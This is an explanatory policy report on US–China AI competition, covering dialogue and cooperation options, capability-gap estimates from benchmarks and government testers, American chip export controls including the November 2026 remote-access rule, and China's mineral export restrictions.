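# US–China AI competition and the feasibility of joint ventures and shared safety talks

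## What the two countries compete over and what cooperation could mean

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI). *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) credits them together with most of the world's progress in the field. Each government wants its country to lead and restricts what the other can obtain. In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping nonetheless agreed to hold official talks on AI (the AI Dialogue) and to set up an incident channel, a direct line for telling each other about serious AI incidents. American officials call the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence", or "SI", is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Trump has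 refused a joint venture to develop AI.

Both governments regard leadership in advanced AI as a source of economic strength and national security. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead of American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). He wants to keep that lead through the companies' own innovation, their access to the best chips, and "smart policy". In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), the Chinese scholars Xiao, Sun and colleagues accept that no major power wants to fall behind in a technology with such economic and military weight. They add that AI also carries risks that cross borders, and the case for cooperation starts from those risks.

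The two countries may be pursuing somewhat different goals in AI. Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund quoted in China Daily, thinks they innovate in very different ways, with the Americans pursuing "the development of intelligence itself" through large models and massive computing power. This is one economist's view, and Chinese companies also train large general-purpose models.

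### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. A general-purpose model can write text, produce computer code or plan a trip, whereas older systems did one job each. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. They start with a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set how strongly each unit acts on the next. The developers feed the network a huge number of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it.

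Training needs chips, data, algorithms, skilled staff and electric power.

AI models run on specialised chips, whose processing power is called compute. Engineers measure compute in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. The first stage of training uses the most compute, occupying tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. A model also needs compute every time someone uses it, and recent "reasoning" models need more because they generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. A chip shortage therefore makes it harder for a country's companies both to train models and to serve millions of users.

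The data come largely from the internet, and workers collect, clean and filter them before training. The algorithms include the design of the network, the method for adjusting its weights, and techniques for getting more out of the same chips. One such technique is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one to save part of the work. Staff matter most in the later stages, when they refine the raw model for particular uses, test it and correct it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues.

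A data centre full of chips consumes electricity on the scale of heavy industry. Trump told Fox News in May 2026 that he had allowed AI companies to build their own power plants, and he credited that decision for the American lead. Geopolitechs reproduces the interview in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

A government can control some of these ingredients far more easily than others. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but an algorithm can cross a border in a published paper or in the head of an engineer who changes jobs. An agreement to exchange "know-how" can therefore be much harder to contain than an agreement to sell a fixed number of chips.

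The weights are the most concentrated asset of all. Some companies keep them on their own servers and let customers send in questions over the internet, which lets the companies watch for abuse, block a user or fix a fault for everyone at once. Others release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines. Researchers and small firms gain a great deal from this, but users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies, as Bengio and colleagues stress. Even these developers usually keep their training data and training code private, so a rival who downloads the weights gets a working model but only some of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

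The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the main providers of open-weight models, and the American company OpenAI has also released some. So a good deal of AI technology already passes between the two countries without any agreement between their governments.

### Five forms of cooperation

People who argue about "cooperation with China on AI" often mean different things by it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes coordination, where the parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from collaboration, where they do the work jointly. A finer scale is more useful for judging what is feasible. The two governments could talk, warn each other of incidents, share safety methods, accept limits that the other side can check, or build AI together, with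 each option requiring both sides to give up more than the one before.

An everyday case helps to keep these apart. Suppose that two rival restaurants share a wall, and that both owners worry about fire.

**Talking.** The owners meet for coffee and describe what worries them. This takes an hour and reveals only what they choose to mention. Between countries, Track 1 talks are between officials, who speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are between scholars, companies or former officials, who can speak more freely because they cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review for the United States Institute of Peace, puts a typical Track 2 meeting at 15 to 20 people and describes an intermediate "track 1.5", which officials attend in a quasi-official capacity.

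Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019. Part of the work went into three reports on terminology, which matters because two sides that understand a word differently can agree on a sentence without agreeing on what it means. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua scholars, argues that such meetings build a consensus among experts that can later support official talks. He works at the centre that co-hosts them, which is a reason to give his view somewhat less weight. Fisher and colleagues themselves call parts of the evidence on the effects of dialogue dubious, and their review concerns conflicts between ethnic and other identity groups, which differ greatly from rivalry over a technology.

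**Warning of incidents.** A government that reports an AI incident admits a failure, and may reveal what its systems can do or how it discovered the fault. In return, reporting can help keep the other government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's, explains that as AI systems act with more independence, a government affected by a malfunction may struggle to tell it from a deliberate attack, and may respond as if it were one. The incident channel is meant for such warnings, and its value depends on whether the government responsible for the system reports the incident early and whether the other believes the report.

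**Sharing safety methods.** The United States and China could explain to each other how they test AI models for dangerous abilities without revealing how they build them. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November 2026 that he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

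The Cold War offers a good precedent for cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this worked because both countries gained from fewer accidents and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing details of the weapons.

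AI safety methods cannot always be separated from methods that improve products. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. This makes models both safer and better products, so a country that teaches the technique to a rival helps it with both. Sharing tests for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon raises another difficulty, because a good test may itself contain sensitive information.

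**Accepting checked limits.** Both owners agree to keep no more than four gas bottles in the cellar, and each lets an inspector go down and count. Each gives up some freedom of action and some privacy. Checking that the other party keeps an agreement is called verification, and its rules can be detailed. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, member states may fly unarmed aircraft with standard sensors over each other's territory, and the country below may inspect the aircraft before it takes off. An AI agreement might cap the compute used in a single training run or forbid a particular use.

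The city can fine a restaurant owner who cheats, but no one has authority over the American and Chinese governments, so the check alone has to convince each of them.

A pledge without verification requires much less of the two countries and is closer to simply talking. In November 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described no way of verifying this in the remarks reported in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump has been unenthusiastic about limits in general. He told Fox News in May that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", although he said in the same interview that he wanted some.

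**Building AI together.** A joint venture is a company or project that both sides own or run, pooling money, staff or technology. Each partner sees how the other works and keeps what its people have learned, even if the venture later fails. Rivals have done this before. The American and Russian space agencies are partners in the International Space Station, and several rival powers share the cost of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor. Bucknall and colleagues say the usual motive is that a project costs more than any one participant can pay or needs skills that no one participant has. That motive looks weak in AI, where companies in both countries already build advanced models on their own. Pooling resources does not guarantee speed either, since ITER is nine years behind schedule.

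The order of the five is a rule of thumb, because a careless remark at a meeting can give away more than a well-designed inspection. Bucknall and colleagues insist that the risk depends on the specific subject. They rate verification research as one of the safer things for rivals to do together, even though accepting verification is among the most demanding commitments they could make. Two governments could sensibly work out how to verify a limit long before either agrees to one.

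The feasibility of cooperation depends on its form, because each form requires the two governments to give up something different, from a few days of officials' time to the methods behind their best models. A government set on winning can hold talks and share warnings without weakening its position much, but limits and joint projects reduce the lead it is competing for.

### The government bodies that act

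On the American side, the White House decides. Its National Security Council, the staff that coordinates foreign and defence policy for the president, led the official AI talks of 2024 together with the State Department, according to Geopolitechs. In 2026 the Treasury, through Bessent, became the public voice of the AI Dialogue. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, which forbid or license the transfer of goods, software or know-how to foreigners. It tightened them again on 16 November 2026, and the new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that the Treasury and the State Department helped draft these rules. Bessent had earlier voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions, then played them down. The Pentagon,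 the US defence department, would have to carry out any promise about military AI.

China's Foreign Ministry announced the new dialogue in May 2026. Its department for North America and Oceania had led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks, with support from several other bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes and enforces the rules for AI services offered to the Chinese public. According to Geopolitechs, this line-up suggests that Chinese officials saw the talks partly as a way to steady overall relations with the United States, while the Americans came to discuss security and technology.

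The Commerce Ministry has since taken a larger part. Its spokesperson He Yadong announced in September 2026 that the two sides had held a first AI dialogue within their regular economic and trade consultations, as the Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). In November the ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American chip rules. AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and chips, which brings in senior people but also exposes the safety talks to trade disputes.

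China's military, the People's Liberation Army, answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. Geopolitechs names no military body from either country among the participants in the 2024 talks. The armed forces would have to keep any pledge on military AI that diplomats and finance officials negotiate.

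## Who leads in AI, and by how much

President Trump has said that the United States is leading China in AI "by a lot". That is fair for chips and money, but it exaggerates the lead in models, since most estimates put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. China has its own advantages, above all in electricity and in the number of factories that could use AI.

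### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers compare AI models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems in mathematics, programming, science and other fields. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 126 on this index, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) 158.

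The capability lag on a given day is the time since the leader first passed the score of the follower's best model. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6, on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so K2.6 was about five months behind. However, both scores have a margin of error of several points, and treating a two-point difference as a tie gives a shorter lag.

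Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the best closed model for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The open model lagged by an average of four months on a lenient test, under which an open model has caught up with an older closed model unless the closed model is clearly better. The average lag was six months if the open model had to score higher outright.

The size of the lag depends on how it is defined. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and an earlier estimate was nearer 15. At that pace, a four-month lag should be worth about 5 points, but the measured gap averaged 8 points, which would take between six and seven months to close. The true lag is probably closer to six months than to the headline figure of four.

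Even six months may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. American companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves for a while, so outsiders can't score them.

The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between Chinese and American ones. OpenAI and Google have released open-weight models, and Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed. When Epoch AI sorted models by country instead, the Chinese lag averaged seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. The two gaps have looked similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. If Chinese companies stopped publishing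 their weights, the open-to-closed gap would no longer be much use for estimating China's lag.

### What government testers found

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and placed the model about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5 (CAISI 2026). By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models that were two months old.

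The choice of tests explains the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 solved 96% or 97% of the problems on three mathematics benchmarks, about as many as the American models. But it scored 44% against 78% for GPT-5.5 on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, so companies couldn't prepare their models for it. It also scored 46% against 79% on a partly private test of abstract reasoning, and 32% against 71% on hacking challenges.

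CAISI combined the results with a method from school examinations, item response theory, which treats each model as a pupil and each task as an exam question. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 90% of the time. The eight-month lead therefore makes a large difference to someone who needs the harder tasks done.

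CAISI's figure warrants some caution because CAISI is part of the department that runs the American export controls. But it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results. Epoch used different data and found an average gap of seven months, which is close to CAISI's figure.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the gap only in hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, finds that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, trail closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model almost seven months older. The lag therefore seems to grow when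 a model has to carry out a long plan, although the institute considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns against inferring anything about other abilities from these results.

The newest figures show no further narrowing of the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap on hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. In September, the gap was about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built furniture.

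A small difference in score can take a long time to make up. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 declared the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) reports that the best American model led by just 2.7% in March. But the 8 points between open and closed models on Epoch's index are only about 5% of the top score, and they correspond to half a year of work at the frontier.

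### Kimi K3

The argument intensified sharply on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this strong until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026). A few weeks earlier, officials had told Axios that China was catching up faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated (*Behind the Curtain*, 2026). After the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that America's "commanding lead" was gone.

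K3 was very good at some things. It came first in a ranking of front-end coding (programming what users see on a website) in which people vote for the result they prefer. It scored 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reports. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, ranked K3 third in the world on its general index, about level with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

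Moonshot AI claimed less for its model than some headlines did. Its release post, *Kimi K3*, says the model trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The gap was large in hard mathematics, where K3 solved about 39% of the most difficult problems in the FrontierMath benchmark and some American models come close to 90%.

K3 also did much worse at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never turned one into full control of the target, whereas the strongest American models did so for 20 on average. On the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. Yet it completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, so it can break into a small, badly defended network without human help once someone has given it a way in. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the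 tests as evidence that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models". He was right, although the tests covered only hacking and the testers called them preliminary.

Estimates of how many months K3 was behind depend on which American model one counts from, because companies release models in jumps. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that counting from the nearest leading model below the follower overestimates the lag, while counting from the nearest one above underestimates it. K3 was about level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released 12 weeks earlier. It fell short of Fable 5, which had come out in June, so the frontier had moved past K3 only a month or so before. K3 can therefore be described as three months behind or, in the headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with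 U.S*, a "couple of weeks" behind. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's models and compare the lines, which avoids the problem but needs more than one new model.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that K3 had overturned the accepted view that Chinese models lag by six to eight months. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, answered that K3 does better on benchmarks than in practical use, and that a preliminary score on Epoch's index puts it exactly on the existing Chinese trend. The sceptics have the stronger case, because K3 came within weeks of the frontier on some tasks but was far behind on others, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which they were already preparing in July.

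Axios put K3's cost at 40% below that of Opus 4.8, and many customers value a cheaper model that they can run on their own machines more than the best one. But a low price per word does not always make a model cheap to use. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked K3 second only to Fable 5 on a test of office work, but found that it cost more to run than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. DeepSeek's models are stronger evidence that Chinese AI is cheaper. UK AISI estimated that one long hacking run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek got less far.

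### Chips, power, money and people

China is furthest behind in chips. The hardest step in making an advanced chip is printing its circuits, and the finest patterns need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and American pressure has kept it from selling them to China since 2019. Chinese chipmakers have instead used older, second-hand machines, according to Asia Times (2026). These can still produce fairly advanced chips by printing a layer in several passes, but each extra pass takes time and spoils more chips.

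Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under an American licence, because they are trying to build their own (both remarks reported in TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*). This is an estimate from an official with an interest in showing that American policy works. The low orders are ambiguous too, since a company may turn down a foreign chip because the domestic one is good enough or because it doesn't want to depend on a supplier that Washington can cut off. But Chinese companies have smuggled Nvidia chips and trained models in South-East Asian data centres, which suggests that their own chips do not yet meet their needs.

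China leads in electricity, generating more than twice as much as the United States. An American company may have chips but not the power to run them, which is why Trump's permission for AI companies to build their own power plants matters. For now, though, extra power is of limited use to a Chinese company that can't get the chips.

DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) notes that American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on advancing the frontier. The economist Zhu Min told a World Economic Forum panel in June 2026 that American capital goes to a handful of top model companies, while Chinese capital goes to applications and industry. In his view China's greatest advantage is "having more use cases, more factories, more diverse industries and cost-conscious business owners". He expects AI to spread fastest in factories, because owners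 can see at once whether a system reduces the number of faulty parts. This is a forecast, and the amount of investment and the number of factories don't measure how much Chinese industry has gained from AI so far.

There is better evidence that people use Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress, counts more than 100,000 models that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen family, the largest such group on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The paper describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. Most of this activity earns Alibaba nothing directly and takes place worldwide, so it measures influence more than Chinese productivity.

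Talent is the hardest of these to compare, because a few dozen exceptional engineers can matter more than thousands of ordinary ones. The United States still leads in high-impact patents, according to Business Today. But China no longer depends on one brilliant team. In November 2025, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models near the frontier, and Moonshot itself designed two of the techniques that K3 relies on.

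### Why fewer chips have not meant much weaker models

Epoch's estimates of training compute show how little the Chinese companies have managed with. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative.

| Model | Country | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
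| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 scored about the same as Grok 4 half a year after it, with roughly 1/86 of the compute. It is also a far better model than GPT-4, with little more than a quarter of the compute GPT-4 used three years earlier.

Part of the explanation is that engineers everywhere keep finding ways to get more from each chip. Asia Times describes two that Chinese companies use heavily. A "mixture of experts" model has many specialised parts and uses only a few of them for any one question. With "sparse attention", a model processes only the most relevant passages of a long text. Distillation probably helped too, although how much is disputed. A follower also avoids many of the expensive experiments that the leader had to run, because it already knows the goal is achievable.

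Whether this can last depends on how fast each country's compute grows. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5. If the compute behind the leading models quadruples every year, that difference takes about 21 months to make up. K2.5 would have been that far behind if only compute mattered. Instead, it came within 2 points of GPT-5 in less than six months, so better methods and borrowed results must have covered the rest.

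If Chinese compute also quadruples every year, the ratio stays at 11 and the lag need not grow, even though the absolute difference in chips becomes huge. If it only doubles, the ratio doubles each year, and Chinese companies fall a further six months behind every year unless they find new ways to use compute more efficiently. American companies can adopt most of those methods too, since Chinese companies publish so much of their work. Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, so it can keep a follower close to the leader but is a poor way to overtake.

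The chip shortage has not widened the gap so far. China's lag has stayed mostly between four and eight months since 2024, although Washington banned the export of high-end Nvidia chips to China in October 2022. But thezvi attributes much of the improvement in Moonshot's K3 to its size and expects that it will be "a while" before Moonshot can make another such jump. China can probably stay within a year of the American frontier as long as it keeps getting some foreign chips, whether bought, rented or smuggled. Taking a lasting lead would be much harder without good chips of its own.

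Benchmarks also don't show the worst effect of a chip shortage, because they measure how well one copy of a model performs, and one copy needs relatively few chips. A country with few chips can have a model as good as GPT-5.5 and still get much less work out of it because it can't run thousands of copies at once.

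## How each country restricts the other's access to technology

The United States tries to keep the most powerful AI chips away from Chinese companies. China limits exports of minerals that American manufacturers need, and it decides how many American chips its own companies may buy. The American controls have left China short of compute but have not widened the American lead in AI models, partly because Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. The United States did not act firmly against this until November 2026.

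### How a chip control works

An American chip control starts from a measure of performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, calculates each chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Nvidia's H100 and H200 can each do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. Their TPP is the same for 8-bit numbers, on which they do twice as many operations. Since October 2023, the main US export-control threshold for a data-centre chip has been a TPP of 4,800, with a lower threshold for chips that have high performance relative to their area.

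Sellers need a licence to export chips above the threshold to certain places and buyers. Before November 2026 these were about 40 countries, plus any company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever it operated, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. BIS can weigh each application on its merits or start from a presumption of refusal, which comes close to a ban. The rules also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, such as the Nvidia chips TSMC makes in Taiwan.

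The seller must also check who will use the chips. The legal test is whether the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use. Under the November rule, BIS presumes the seller has this knowledge if a foreign data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Chinese companies have found several ways around these controls. A smuggler can buy chips through a company in a permitted country and send them on to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US bars from China. The patterns can't show where the chips were, so the developers may have smuggled them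 in or rented them abroad.

Renting computing capacity abroad was easier, and it appeared to be legal. A Chinese company could send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia and get a trained model back without any chip entering China. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity is a service, which the export rules did not cover. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years. That is roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of the growth to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

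A Chinese company can also design its own chip and order it from a foreign factory. Since January 2025, factories have had to presume that an advanced chip falls under the controls unless they can show otherwise or BIS trusts the designer. The November rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

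### The controls since October 2022

The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them, and tightened them a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the aim as restricting China's ability to obtain technology for modernising its armed forces. Further rules on chips and chipmaking equipment followed in December 2024. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule, which American companies and allied governments had protested against. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia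 sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

### The H200 sales

The H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the chip Nvidia designed for China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

In January 2026, BIS changed its policy on exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia may send China and Macau no more than half of what it sells to American customers for use in the United States, and the sales must not reduce the supply to those customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which also lets the government collect a 25% tariff when they arrive from Taiwan.

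Washington approved about 10 Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. A Reuters report in Business Standard, *US clears Nvidia H200 chip sales to Chinese firms*, put the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, while the Financial Times reported up to 100,000.

Very few of these chips reached mainland China. None had arrived by mid-May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had, according to Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 each. Each delivery was 2.5% of the 400,000 or more chips that these two companies and Alibaba had approval to buy, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, so the two together made up 5%. Several other Chinese companies later obtained similar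 amounts. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to the Reuters text in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

Beijing has been restricting companies' purchases of the chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has to approve each one, and regulators want companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong can't make much use of the chips. Tom's Hardware calculates that 500,000 of them would need about 625 megawatts, and the city's 47 data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts.

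Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that the Chinese government wanted its companies to keep investing in domestic chips. Lutnick was defending his own policy, but Reuters' sources also described pressure in Beijing to block or tightly vet the orders. Security worries may have contributed. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden features that would let an outsider control a chip) in the H20, and Beijing later barred foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

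Even the small deliveries matter for training. At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H200s could do the computation used to train Kimi K2.5 in about 17 days, but they would be far too few to serve hundreds of millions of users.

Nvidia itself stopped shipping licensed chips of the Hopper family, which includes the H200, to China, at least for a time. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said so on 17 November without giving a reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter to 25 October, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. The previous chief executive, Jensen Huang, the industry's leading opponent of chip controls, had resigned the week before Kress's statement in a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's dealings with China. He returned on 23 November with Trump's help.

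### The rule of 16 November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Iran and North Korea. BIS will review applications case by case.

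A significant volume means more than 12 million TPP in total across all the chips the customer can use. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both figures can be right because the newer chips have more than twice the TPP. At 40% of top speed, 750 H100s would take about seven and a half months to do the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, so a company that stays under the limit would struggle to keep up with the frontier. Splitting a job across several sites wouldn't avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centres as one.

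The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion to China especially high there. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals between pre-approved companies.

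Suppose a data centre in Malaysia orders 5,000 H200s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The supplier needs a licence both because the data centre is in Malaysia and because the customer renting the chips is Chinese. If an American company owned the data centre, the supplier would need a licence only because of the Chinese customer. The same would be true if the data centre were in Germany, and there the supplier would need no licence if the Chinese company rented 700 chips instead of 1,000.

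BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as software that suggests products in an online shop or ranks posts on a social network. WilmerHale notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content, so it covers TikTok's feed but not a chatbot. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

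The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over rented chips. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered much of this renting, because that rule banned exports "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review points out that this makes the ban apply retroactively to renting that had appeared lawful. A data-centre owner could plausibly argue in court that Congress never gave BIS this power.

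The United States has also restricted access to models. In June 2026, foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models was suspended. Such a measure only works with closed models. The November rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, so American export rules no longer have a special category for them.

### China's controls

China's strongest restrictions are on industrial raw materials. Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of 17 metals, for strong magnets and other products. Estimates of China's share of the world's rare earth refining range from about 70% (Exame, *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA*, 2026) to more than 90% (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026). Gallium, germanium and antimony go into chips, satellites and weapons.

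| Chinese control | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on dual-use exports (goods with civilian and military uses) to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for some processing and battery technology | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

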